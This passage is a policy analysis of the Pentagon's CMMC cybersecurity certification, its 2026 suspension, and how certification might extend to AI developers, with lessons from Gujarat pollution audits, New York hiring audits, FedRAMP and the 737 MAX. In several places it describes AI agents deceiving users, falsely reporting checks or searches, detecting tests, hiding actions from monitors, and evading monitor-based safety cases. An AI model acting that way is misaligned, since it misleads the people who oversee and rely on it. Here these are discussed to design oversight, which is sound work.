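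With the large gaps closed, the shop scores 98 and hires an assessment organization. The Cyber AB, a private body under contract to the Pentagon, authorizes and accredits these organizations. Each must first pass a Level 2 assessment of its own systems by the Pentagon's center. The assessors read the shop's policies and technical records, interview employees and test some of the measures. They might ask a machinist to log in while they watch. If they agree with the score, the shop receives conditional status and has 180 days to fix the other twelve gaps. The assessors then check the repairs. If the shop misses the deadline, its status expires and it can't win contracts that require such a status.

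A senior executive must also affirm, by name, that the shop meets the requirements, and repeat this every year. A shop could still switch off its new login system the week after the assessors left, but to keep its certificate for the full three years, the executive would have to make a false statement in their own name, which the government can use in a fraud case.

The shop's customer, the prime contractor, has to make sure that its subcontractors hold the right status too. CSIS found that primes often can't predict which drawings they will need to share, so they have asked for Level 2 from small suppliers whose current work involves no CUI. The government adds to the confusion by marking CUI inconsistently, as contractors told the Pentagon in 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). Even a supplier that implements every control correctly may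 not know which of its computers the rules cover.

### Too few assessors

By December 2025 The Cyber AB had authorized 92 assessment organizations. Another 14 had passed the Pentagon's check and were waiting for authorization, and 14 more were waiting for the check. There were 633 certified assessors, of whom 290 could lead an assessment. GAO reports these figures but not how many contractors the organizations had certified. In May 2026 there were still only around 100 organizations, and *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) cites experts who said the program needed thousands of assessors.

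By the Pentagon's estimates, 77,000 firms would each need an assessment every three years, or about 25,500 assessments a year. With 290 lead assessors, each would have to complete 88 a year, or one every three working days. The Pentagon had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors, although the demand would not have arrived all at once and more people would presumably have trained as assessors once the work was certain.

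GAO compared the Pentagon's plans with seven elements of a good strategy and found that they fully addressed six and partly addressed the seventh, an analysis of outside factors that could derail the program. Officials said they had not analyzed these factors because the department didn't control them, though a department can plan for things it doesn't control. They said senior leaders could waive the assessments if the shortage became serious. GAO replied that waivers would leave the shortage in place and that frequent use of them could defeat the program's purpose. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendation.

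The buyers weren't ready either. The program office wanted about 113,000 members of the acquisition workforce to take an introductory online course within a year of the program's start. Seven months after the course opened, 267 had finished it.

NIST published a third revision of the security standard, SP 800-171, in May 2024, but CMMC assessors still use the second, from 2020. Once the Pentagon adopts the new version, updating the training and exams could take up to another year. A certification program needs stable rules so that thousands of people can apply them the same way, which makes it slow to respond to new kinds of attack.

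### The 2026 suspension

The Pentagon planned to introduce CMMC in four phases. In Phase I, from November 2025, suppliers could generally qualify by assessing themselves. Phase II, from November 10, 2026, would have normally required outside certification for many contracts involving CUI. Level 3 assessments would have followed a year later, and full coverage in November 2028.

On July 13, 2026, the department suspended Phase II. In its announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (Department of War, 2026), it said the program's "prohibitive compliance costs" were driving innovative companies out of defense work. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, wrote in her memorandum that CMMC was "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the supplier base quickly (Ramish and Prince, 2026, *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*). The memorandum also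 stopped the two later phases. Officials declined to rule out canceling the program, according to Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*.

Some program offices had already started requiring outside assessments. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026), the department told contracting officers to remove those requirements, and any for Level 3, from current solicitations and existing contracts. The machine shop in the example would therefore go back to assessing its own compliance, which the government might spot-check. It would still have to implement all 110 controls under the 2016 requirements.

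That continuing duty weakens the cost argument. CSIS notes that some critics confuse the price of an outside assessment with the larger price of meeting the standard. If the shop buys a new login system to pass its assessment, it is paying for something its contracts have required since 2017. The suspension should save it only the assessor's fee and the work of preparing for the visit, and if it saves much more, the shop probably wasn't complying before.

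The department's own industry survey offers some support for this view. *CMMC Pause*, a blog post by the cybersecurity vendor Hive Systems, summarizes Federal News Network's reporting on internal Pentagon summaries of the 997 responses, 509 of them from defense firms. Respondents often complained about software licenses, specialized systems, documentation and uncertainty over what they had to protect. Some also objected to assessment fees, so the department's concern had some basis, but ending the assessments would remove only part of the burden.

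Davies makes a better argument, that the program checks the wrong thing. "Compliance doesn't equal security," she told a conference in September, Harper reports. She wants to replace "point-in-time assessments" with continuous ones that keep pace with attackers. She also noted that CMMC never addressed the computers that run production lines. The program protects only information such as drawings, but a hacker who stops a factory may do more harm than one who copies a drawing.

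Her criticism of periodic checks is fair, but it applies equally to the self-assessments she kept, which are also periodic and which nobody outside the company has to confirm. The department removed the outside check before it had a continuous one to replace it. Davies acknowledged that assessors had asked how anyone would now prove that suppliers follow the rules, and said the department still had to resolve this.

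More than half of the respondents supported a pause and some degree of reform, she said. But Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer and one of CMMC's main architects, argues in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026) that this is the wrong time to loosen the standard. The Cyber AB defends assessment by private firms but supports cutting costs and duplicate paperwork. Both it and the assessors have an interest in the outcome.

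The Pentagon had relied on self-assessments for most of a decade when it asked industry whether they improve cybersecurity in practice. This was one of seven questions it asked, which the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) lists.

By late October a task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Hive Systems describes them as including:

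- clearer guidance for assessors and better marking of CUI
- credit for work that a supplier has already done under another cybersecurity framework
- different deadlines for fixing some gaps
- a move to the third revision of the NIST standard
- a narrower restart of Phase II

The department had approved none of these by October 30, and Phase II did not begin on November 10. Nine years passed between the 2016 requirements and the first rule that made suppliers declare compliance before winning a contract. Outside verification was to become routine after ten years and cover every relevant contract after twelve, but it now has no scheduled date.

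### Whether security improved

Some evidence suggests that suppliers have adopted more controls. Contractors' self-assessment scores reached a record high in August 2026, but many of the same contractors doubted that their scores were accurate (Poireault, 2026, *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*). Two surveys that month, by the vendors Kiteworks and CyberSheath, found that contractors had become more confident that they complied, while their ability to prove it lagged behind (Kovacs, 2026, *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*).

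Many firms also seem to have kept working toward certification after the pause. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that in a survey by Redspin, an assessment company, most respondents had a Level 2 certificate or were still pursuing one, and spending had hardly changed. Some may have expected the requirement to return, or may have had customers who wanted the certificate anyway.

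These vendors earn money from compliance work, and a company that answers a survey about CMMC probably takes CMMC more seriously than one that doesn't. The doubts about accuracy are more believable than the high scores, since contractors have little reason to invent doubts. The Pentagon could settle much of the uncertainty by publishing each certified firm's self-assessed score alongside the score its assessors gave it.

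There is no evidence that CMMC prevented breaches. In 2021 GAO criticized the Pentagon for having no measures of results, such as reduced risk to sensitive information. GAO says the Pentagon has since acted on its recommendation to address this, but GAO's 2026 review covers planning and capacity and gives no figures on whether attackers now steal less. The Pentagon's suspension announcement discusses cost at length but gives no such figures either. This lack of evidence doesn't mean that the program failed, because it had been in contracts for only eight months, mostly as self-assessment, which is too short a time to show much.

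Breach counts alone would be a poor measure of the program's effect, even after several years. A company with good logs discovers intrusions that a careless one never notices, so certified firms might report more breaches than the rest. The firms that certify first were probably already careful. The Pentagon could have measured the program's effect during the phased rollout by randomly choosing which contracts needed certification first, then having the same testers try to break into both groups of suppliers.

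The National Security Agency offers defense contractors free automated tests that imitate an attacker inside their networks, and more than 500 participants were using them in August 2025. If the agency compared the results for certified and uncertified firms of similar size, the Pentagon would at least learn whether certified firms' networks are harder to attack.

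## What certifying an AI developer would involve

Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) assesses the security of a supplier's computer systems. An AI developer could pass that assessment and still train a model that falsely claims to have checked a file, so the Pentagon can't certify AI developers just by sending them CMMC assessors. It would first have to decide what a certificate for AI developers should establish.

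### Four possible certificates

When a commander is deciding whether an AI logistics agent may place fuel orders without an officer's approval, how much the developer's certificate helps her depends on what the assessor examined.

If the assessor examined the lab's *security*, she knows that outsiders would find it hard to steal the model or tamper with its training data. That matters because an enemy who altered the model could misdirect her fuel. But she still doesn't know how the unaltered model behaves.

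A certificate for the lab's *management process* means that someone at the lab is responsible for each known risk, and that the lab tests its models and investigates faults. If one of the lab's AI agents cancels another unit's delivery, the customer can expect the lab to respond competently. But the assessor may never have asked whether the lab's tests could detect beforehand an agent that would do this.

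The assessor might instead have checked the *evidence about one model*, confirming that the lab ran the tests it described on this version and reported every result. That is much closer to what she needs, but she would still have to find out whether the test tasks resembled her own and whether the integrator had since changed the agent's instructions or tools.

She wants a certificate of *behavior*, a guarantee that the agent won't take unauthorized actions. No assessor can honestly sign that today because model tests are too limited. An assessor could certify a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 on a named set of tasks, but that would be evidence only about one model under test conditions.

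A busy commander could easily mistake any of the other certificates for a guarantee of behavior. An issuer could reduce that risk by printing the model version, the permitted tools, the network and an expiry date on the certificate. The lab should hold the certificates for security and process, but evidence about the finished agent has to come partly from the integrator.

### What Congress has ordered

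Congress put two sections on AI security into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (U.S. Congress, 2025) gave the Pentagon 180 days to adopt a policy on the cybersecurity "and associated governance" of its AI. The policy must cover threats such as model tampering, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads. It must also set standards for testing and auditing, but only to protect AI systems "against corruption and unauthorized manipulation". The section doesn't mention CMMC and puts no direct duty on suppliers.

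Section 1512 also required a report to the two Armed Services committees by August 31, 2026, on gaps in the department's AI security and any new powers it needs. Three weeks before the deadline, the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* described the report as still due. There has been no public sign of it since. The law doesn't require publication, so the department may have delivered the report privately, in which case suppliers still can't see its recommendations.

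*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (U.S. Congress, 2025) is the provision that could lead to a certificate. It requires the Pentagon to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it acquires, then amend the DFARS, "or take other similar action", to make suppliers follow them. As far as feasible, the framework must extend the Pentagon's existing programs, and Congress names CMMC as one of these. The strictest tier, for the most capable systems, should give protection similar to that of national security systems.

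The drafters can start from the Pentagon chief information officer's existing guidance on fitting security controls to AI systems.

The duty covers any company with "a contract or other agreement" with the department to develop, deploy, store or host such AI. "Other agreement" presumably includes other transactions (OTs), to which the Pentagon would have to apply the duty through "other similar action" rather than the DFARS. But a lab that supplies its model through an integrator may have no agreement with the department. Read literally, section 1513 doesn't cover that lab, even though the section lists model weights and training data among the things that need protection.

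The framework covers model behavior only when someone has tampered with the model, for instance by poisoning its training data. It doesn't address a model that deceives its users because of how the lab trained it in good faith. Congress also lists the software a lab uses to evaluate whether a model is trustworthy as something to protect. Section 1513 would require a covered lab to protect that software from theft, but not to run it.

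Congress set no deadline for putting the framework into effect, and CMMC itself took years, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026). The only date is for a status report to Congress, which was due on June 16, 2026. In July, the Washington Examiner's *Binders won't stop bullets* noted that this date had passed and said the real question was what the framework would do. The Pentagon suspended CMMC's outside assessments the same month, so Congress has ordered an extension to a program that is under review.

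The politics aren't favorable either. In June, President Trump signed an executive order on cyber defense that rejects a new licensing regime for AI development, according to the Examiner's August article. A lab without a procurement certificate could still sell to everybody else, so the certificate isn't a license, but officials who dislike licensing will probably be suspicious of certification too. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) note in *The NDAA* that Congress told the Pentagon to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the benefits of security, and they expect Hegseth's department to lean toward speed.

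Another section of the same law comes closer to addressing alignment. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (U.S. Congress, 2025) gives a team drawn from across the Pentagon until June 1, 2027 to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. The framework must include performance standards, test procedures, ethical principles and requirements for documenting how a model was developed. The Pentagon must then assess all its major AI systems by January 1, 2028. It could add tests for deception and unauthorized action to the framework, but Congress doesn't require them.

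Basumallik and colleagues criticize the schedule because labs release new frontier models many times a year. They also object to the definition of a "major" system, which requires at least 500 users a year and excludes systems used only for research or testing. Under this definition, a targeting tool with 40 users could be exempt from mandatory assessment, while a popular assistant for drafting training plans might have to be assessed.

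The Section 1533 assessment covers the Pentagon's systems, and a lab has to contribute evidence only if its contract requires that. The team's assigned leader is the Chief Digital and AI Officer, whose office is also short of staff. In *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), GAO found that the office faced workforce and collaboration problems in carrying out the department's existing policy on responsible AI. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's work appeared under a new name in November, the Super Intelligence Office, and that experts were urging the Pentagon to be as open with the public about it as the old office had been.

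### A standard, a safety case or an audit

If the Pentagon did want a certificate that went beyond security, it could borrow one of several existing designs.

The easiest standard to adopt is **ISO/IEC 42001**, an international standard for managing AI published in December 2023. A company that follows it writes an AI policy, assigns responsibility to named people, assesses the risks of its systems, chooses measures to control them, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. A private certification firm checks that the company does this. The standard sets no limit on how often a model may deceive people. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025, and its models later broke into other organizations' systems during tests. The certificate may still have been accurate, because it covered how the company manages AI and not what the models would do.

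The one legal advantage of ISO/IEC 42001 is that a contracting officer can probably require the certificate, under the exception for customary practice, if commercial customers routinely require it from their AI suppliers.

A **safety case** is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers write them for railways, nuclear plants and military aircraft. For the logistics agent, the main claim might be that it won't disrupt another unit's fuel supply while working in one depot's ordering system. The supplier would support this with smaller claims:

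- The agent's account can't cancel other units' orders.
- In tests, the agent rarely looks for a way around that limit.
- A separate monitor catches most attempts, and an officer can stop the agent in time.

An assessor then challenges each claim. The account settings are easy to check. The other two claims involve numbers, which a supplier may be tempted to multiply. If the agent tries something unauthorized in 1 task out of 10,000, and the monitor misses 1 attempt in 100, then only one task in a million should contain an uncaught attempt. That calculation assumes that the monitor catches the agent's real attempts as reliably as it caught the ones in the trial. An agent that hides its actions could make that assumption false, so a good assessor would ask for evidence that it holds.

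The safety case is the most useful of these designs for a commander because it concerns her use of the agent. It also lets the supplier rely on ordinary precautions, such as narrow permissions, where the evidence about alignment is weak. But it is slow to write, and a new model version or a new tool can invalidate part of it. People can also write one to justify a decision they have already made. An RAF Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. The official review found that those preparing its safety case had widely assumed the plane was safe because it had flown for decades.

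The third design is an **audit of the developer's own safety framework**. The lab publishes the tests and safeguards it intends to use, and an outsider checks whether it used them. Illinois passed the first state law requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). This kind of audit can catch a lab that promised to test for deception but skipped the tests before a hurried release. It is less useful against a lab that promised little, since a modest framework is easier to follow.

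A state law solves one problem with defense contracts because it can bind a lab that doesn't deal directly with the Pentagon. If the law already requires Anthropic to undergo an audit, Palantir can ask Anthropic for the result, and the Pentagon can ask Palantir for it. But the audit won't cover the instructions and permissions Palantir gives the model, and a small company that builds a drone assistant on someone else's model is unlikely to count as a large frontier developer.

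Congress is also considering a much lighter certificate. A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would require companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more to disclose information about their models and security. They would have to certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate and complete, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. This is self-attestation, but the 90-day deadline would make it harder for a lab to leave an old claim uncorrected for three years.

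### British and Japanese military rules

Since November 2024, the UK Ministry of Defence has had a directive on AI called JSP 936 (a Joint Service Publication, the ministry's format for internal rules). The ministry's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) presents the directive as a way to adopt AI quickly while assuring staff, Parliament and the public that the ministry is doing so safely. The directive requires the ministry's AI to comply with national and international law and with five principles, including reliability and human responsibility. It also covers quality, safety, security and assurance throughout a system's life.

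The UK Ministry of Defence still called JSP 936 its "principal policy framework" in a later report on responsible AI, and each major defense organization has appointed a senior officer to oversee compliance, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. The policy applies mainly to the ministry, so it affects suppliers indirectly, when an official needs evidence to approve a system.

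Putting the directive into practice has been harder, and *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) is a whole report on the challenges. The directive's second part, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, isn't public (AI Knowledge Tree, *JSP 936*), so a company without a contact in the ministry can't see how officials will judge its product. Outside assessors may also be hard to find. In September 2025 the British government was still exploring how to support a high-quality market for them (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, 2025).

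Japan's defense ministry issued guidelines in June 2025 for developing military equipment that uses AI. Officials sort projects by risk and review the riskier ones for legality, human involvement and technical soundness. The guidelines are not legislation. Like the British directive, they mainly lead to a decision about a particular system, whereas CMMC gives a company a status that it can keep from one contract to the next.

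### Who checks and who decides

In 2024, Schoemaker drew on the cybersecurity experience to make recommendations for AI for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. He wants the government to sort AI systems into risk tiers and require audits only in the higher ones, because audits are expensive. The White House guidance of the time had only two categories, systems that affect safety and systems that affect rights. He points out that it set the same minimum practices for a robotic sorting arm on an assembly line as for the AI that guides a missile.

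Schoemaker would use outside assessors, since the government lacks enough experts, but leave the final approval to officials. One of the main objections to CMMC was that private firms would decide who could bid for defense work. Frank Kendall, who later became Secretary of the Air Force, argued that the government should make that decision. Schoemaker prefers the model of FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud services, in which an outside assessor writes a report and the government decides whether to authorize the service. He also wants an AI standards center to oversee the assessments, and he wants contracting staff trained before any rule takes effect. With cybersecurity, the Pentagon issued its own training rules only in 2020, when suppliers already had to comply.

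Schoemaker thinks outside audits could work for AI because companies usually sell it as a product, as they do cloud services, and one product is easier to assess than a whole company. Assessing a product is less work, but a model's tier has to depend on its use. A model used as a travel-expenses chatbot might need only the supplier's own statement. If the same model proposes targets, it should need a full safety case, tests that the developer has never seen and a named official who accepts the remaining risk. The integrator will therefore often need a separate approval for each product it builds on the same model.

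### Where the cybersecurity comparison breaks down

CMMC assessors start from an agreed list of 110 requirements. Experts argue about the details, but they understand why a second login code stops a thief who has only a password. There is no similar list of measures known to make a model honest. One obvious candidate is training a model to resist the temptations in a test, but that can raise its score while improving little else. If the Pentagon made such training mandatory, labs could comply fully without making their models more honest. Cybersecurity certification has a much smaller version of the same problem, since the Pentagon still can't show that CMMC prevents breaches.

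CMMC also rests on the assumption that suppliers change slowly. A machine shop may keep the same network for years, and its certificate lasts for three years. A lab that released a new model every two months would release 18 in that time. A certificate for security or management could reasonably remain valid through those releases if the lab kept its practices the same, but a certificate for one model's test results would not cover the models that followed.

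Failures are also harder to recognize in AI than in cybersecurity when an agent stays within its permissions but misleads the person reading its report. Schoemaker observes that a cyber incident usually involves a malicious actor, whereas AI can cause harm while doing the job it was bought for. Investigators who discover that a hacker copied a drawing know that something went wrong. If an agent recommends sending fuel to the wrong depot, the cause could be deception, a poor model or bad data from the depot. Unauthorized actions by an agent may be easier to observe than cyber intrusions, because a well-built agent leaves a complete log of its actions, while many intrusions go unnoticed.

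Certifying AI developers would be easier than certifying contractors' cybersecurity in one respect, because there are far fewer companies to assess. The Pentagon expected 77,000 firms to need outside cybersecurity assessments, but its May 2026 agreements for AI on classified networks were with only eight companies. A small team of specialists could spend weeks at each one. Many products also share the same underlying model, so one careful assessment could inform hundreds of purchases, though a fault the team missed would affect all of them too.

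The comparison works best for the cybersecurity part of certification. Assessors already know how to check who can copy or change a file and whether anyone would notice, and the same checks apply to model weights because they are stored as files. Under section 1513, the Pentagon could certify a lab's protection of its weights before researchers agree on how to measure alignment.

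## Why certified suppliers can still be unsafe

Compliance theatre is meeting the form of a requirement without reducing the risk behind it. In 2019, the Pentagon's inspector general found contractors that had accepted a cybersecurity clause but lacked strong passwords. Some of this is cheating, but how much people cheat depends on the design of the certification scheme as well as on their character. In Gujarat, India, auditors who reported false pollution readings under one set of rules were much more honest under another.

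### Auditors hired by the firms they audit

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat that are likely to pollute heavily have had to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory chooses and pays a certified auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and sends the results to the state regulator. The safeguards look good on paper. Auditors must renew their certification every two years, no firm may audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator can decertify an auditor for false reports.

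Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested this system in a two-year experiment with the regulator. Before the experiment, auditors and factories told the researchers that a factory could buy an audit report for as little as $200 to $300. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around $800, but factories paid about $480 on average, so some auditors presumably never took the samples.

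All 473 eligible factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat took part. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers randomly put about half of them under new rules:

- The researchers picked each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
- The auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool, enough to do the work and make a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements.
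- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers' readings. The least accurate quarter earned $700 per audit and the most accurate half $1,050.

The engineers also rechecked a sample of factories under the old rules, where 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. For airborne particles, auditors reported 7% of factories over the limit, but the engineers found 59%. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings were just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, where a reading passes without looking suspiciously low. Only 19% of the engineers' readings fell in that range.

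The new rules cut false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported more pollution at the factories under the new rules, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the change.

The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules than under the old ones, mainly because water pollution fell. (A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary.) Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's penalties. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70% of the time. It did so less than 10% of the time for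 readings slightly above the limit, so those factories had little to fear from an honest audit.

This evidence is unusually good because the researchers measured the reform's effect on pollution itself. However, it comes from one state over two years, and the researchers acknowledge that the engineers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. Some false reporting also continued under the new rules.

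Under the Pentagon's cybersecurity program, contractors hire their own assessors, as in the old Gujarat system. If AI certification copied this arrangement, assessors could depend even more on their clients. An assessor who specialized in the eight companies with agreements for AI on classified networks could lose an eighth of the market by offending one of them. However, Duflo and colleagues note that auditors in a concentrated market have more of a reputation to protect, though they add that in the United States even very concentrated markets have failed to keep reports reliable without government oversight.

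AI assessors also depend on the lab for access. A pollution engineer can take a sample from the factory's drain, but an AI assessor usually works through an account the lab provides and sees only the model version and records the lab chooses to share. Paying the assessor from a central pool wouldn't change that, so the contract would also have to specify what access the lab must give.

### Hiring software in New York

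An honest auditor can produce a useless report if the rules require only a report. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants. They must have an independent auditor compare the tools' results by race and sex every year, and publish a summary.

The main figure is the impact ratio. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. US regulators commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The city's law requires an audit even if the software is fair, but it sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose software advances women at half the rate of men can comply by publishing that result, though other discrimination laws still apply.

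*Null Compliance* (2024) examined New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which requires employers to publish bias audits and notify applicants. For the study, 155 students searched for these documents as a job applicant might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audits and 13 notices. The other employers may not have broken the law, because each one largely decides whether its software counts. If two employers use the same tool, the one that gives its score less weight may not have to publish an audit, even if the other does. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or isn't covered by it.

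The published audits were also flawed. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) examined 116 of them and found that 83% were missing the race or sex of some applicants. Several were missing it for far more applicants than they included. Some audits used randomly generated applicant scores, which come out nearly equal for every group regardless of how the software treats real people. Another audit used only test data but came with a dashboard of green lights.

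Federal AI buyers could easily end up with similar paperwork. Under the White House's instructions on unbiased AI, an official can confirm that a vendor has supplied a model card and a user guide without learning whether the model claims to have run searches it never ran. Asking for a test score is better, but a lab can raise the score by training on similar tasks, and some models can detect when they are being tested. If the Pentagon published a fixed test with a pass mark, many results would probably pass by a small margin, as the particle readings in Gujarat did.

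### Microsoft's government cloud

In FedRAMP, the cloud approval program that Schoemaker takes as a model for AI, officials rather than private assessors make the final decision. This arrangement protects the government only if the officials are in a position to refuse approval.

ProPublica investigated FedRAMP's review of GCC High, a package of Microsoft services for sensitive government data. The Justice Department began using it in early 2020, and FedRAMP started its own review that April. The reviewers asked for diagrams showing how data moves between servers and where it is encrypted. Some reviewers said that Amazon and Google routinely supplied this detail. Microsoft's answers arrived months apart and never satisfied the reviewers, even for the email service they had chosen to start with.

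Microsoft had hired two assessment firms in turn. According to a former reviewer, both told FedRAMP privately that they couldn't get enough information for a proper assessment. FedRAMP had encouraged these private warnings because it knew assessors might not want to criticize a client in an official report. One of the firms, Kratos, denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet. Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation, and its representative complained that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams.

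In October 2023, FedRAMP ended its evaluation of Microsoft's GCC High after 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions. Microsoft and the Justice Department, which had already deployed the product, objected. A new team resumed the review in 2024 but finished only two of the product's many services. It reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still approved GCC High on December 26 because, according to an internal summary, refusal would affect agencies that already used it.

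By then GCC High had also spread to defense contractors, and Pentagon officials had called FedRAMP to ask about the delay. FedRAMP's rules had let agencies use the product during the review, so each month of delay made the product harder to reject. Such a rule benefits a supplier that answers slowly, whether or not the delay is deliberate.

AI suppliers can become indispensable in the same way. In 2025 the Trump administration announced deals that offered agencies ChatGPT for $1 and Google's Gemini for 47 cents. A later ProPublica article compares these deals with a free Microsoft security upgrade that left federal customers with little choice but to pay for a subscription afterwards. The military's order to remove Claude shows that it can drop a frontier lab, at least when rivals are ready to take over. But it allowed itself six months to do so, and at first it kept using Claude for targeting.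 If officials had discovered during the Iran campaign that the model was falsifying its cross-checks, they would have had to choose between a tool they didn't trust and a sudden gap in their operations.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX was the twelfth variant of an airliner first certified in 1967. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved it in March 2017, and two of the planes crashed within five months of each other, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators found that flight control software called MCAS contributed to both crashes.

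MCAS could push the 737 MAX's nose down. Boeing had told the FAA that MCAS only adjusted the 737's existing speed trim system and would have a limited role. It was therefore "not an area of emphasis" in the certification, Shepardson, Johnson and Rucinski reported for Reuters, citing an inspector general's account.

Boeing designed MCAS for high-speed turns and later adapted it to low speeds. JATR (2019), a review by aviation regulators from several countries, described it as evolving from a relatively benign system into a much more aggressive one. FAA flight test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers told investigators they didn't. Boeing had not rated the risks of the whole system as catastrophic, so its engineers let MCAS rely on a single sensor, according to AINonline (2020). The FAA received the formal risk assessments more than four years into the five-year certification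 process.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process for the 737 MAX. It faulted the process itself, including weak guidance on adding new technology to existing aircraft. It also found that the process didn't ensure enough independence for the Boeing employees who did some of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, went further and blamed regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees. It concluded that two crashes of a "compliant airplane" proved the whole system needed repair.

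An AI supplier could leave out a risk in the same way. Suppose assessors certify a logistics agent that drafts fuel orders for an officer to sign. The integrator later lets it place small orders alone and describes this as a convenience feature of the existing product. If the integrator decides whether the change needs a new assessment, the certificate may stay in force while the agent gains the power to cancel another unit's delivery. Rules that require retesting for new tools and permissions protect the buyer only if the supplier must report every such change and someone else decides what to retest.

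Congress can also leave a risk out of the requirement. In section 1513, it left out deception by a model that nobody has tampered with.

A narrow assessment scope can be legitimate. A machine shop that keeps its drawings on a separate network saves money and probably makes them safer, but the assessor needs to check that the drawings stay on that network.

### What a flawed certificate is still good for

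Defenders of certification can reply that even a poor scheme produces records that someone can use later. When FedRAMP approved GCC High, it attached a report listing the product's deficiencies and warning of unknown risks. An agency that read the report learned more than it would have from Microsoft's advertising. In New York, Gerchick and colleagues could expose the random scores only because the law required employers to publish their audits.

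Certification also gives prosecutors a statement to check. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced the indictment of a former Accenture employee, accusing her of misleading agencies about whether a cloud platform met FedRAMP's standards, hiding its defects from assessors and telling colleagues to do the same during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty. The government has not charged Accenture, which says it reported the matter itself. Without a certification scheme, she could not have been accused of deceiving assessors, and a vague assurance that the platform was "secure" would have been much harder to prosecute. Cybersecurity certification also requires a senior executive to sign a statement each year, so investigators know whom to ask.

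This is a good reason to keep an imperfect scheme, but the threat of liability can also discourage disclosure. A New York employer that publishes a low impact ratio may give evidence to someone who wants to sue for discrimination. The city's fines could in theory reach $547,500 a year, and a lawsuit could cost far more. Auditors told researchers that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An AI lab with cautious lawyers might likewise run fewer tests or describe the results vaguely. The buyer can reduce this risk by naming the tests in the contract, so that a missing result is a breach, and by receiving the results in confidence.

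A certificate can also do harm when buyers trust it too much. Other agencies took the Justice Department's approval of GCC High as a sign that the product met federal standards, while FedRAMP's reviewers still couldn't see how it encrypted data. The warning attached to the final approval may not help much, because agencies often lack the staff for a thorough review, according to ProPublica. A certificate that listed its main gaps on the front page would be less likely to mislead them.

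### Which changes have evidence behind them

The Gujarat reforms have by far the best evidence, but only for the package as a whole. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each part separately, and they doubt that some parts would work alone. They expect that auditors who were paid more but not checked would keep the money or pass some of it back to their clients. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began in the second year, which suggests that the bonus helped, though something else could have changed at the same time. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors became more accurate at factories under the old rules after an engineer had rechecked their work. The researchers estimate that the whole package costs about $1,300 per factory and produces $7,300 in benefits, but they call these figures far from definitive.

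The Pentagon could adapt the package to AI. Labs and integrators would pay a standard fee into a pool, and the Pentagon would choose the assessor. Learning how a lab works takes time, so each assignment should probably last two or three years. A second team would repeat a random fifth of the assessor's tests without warning, on the same model version. The assessor's fee would depend partly on how well the results matched.

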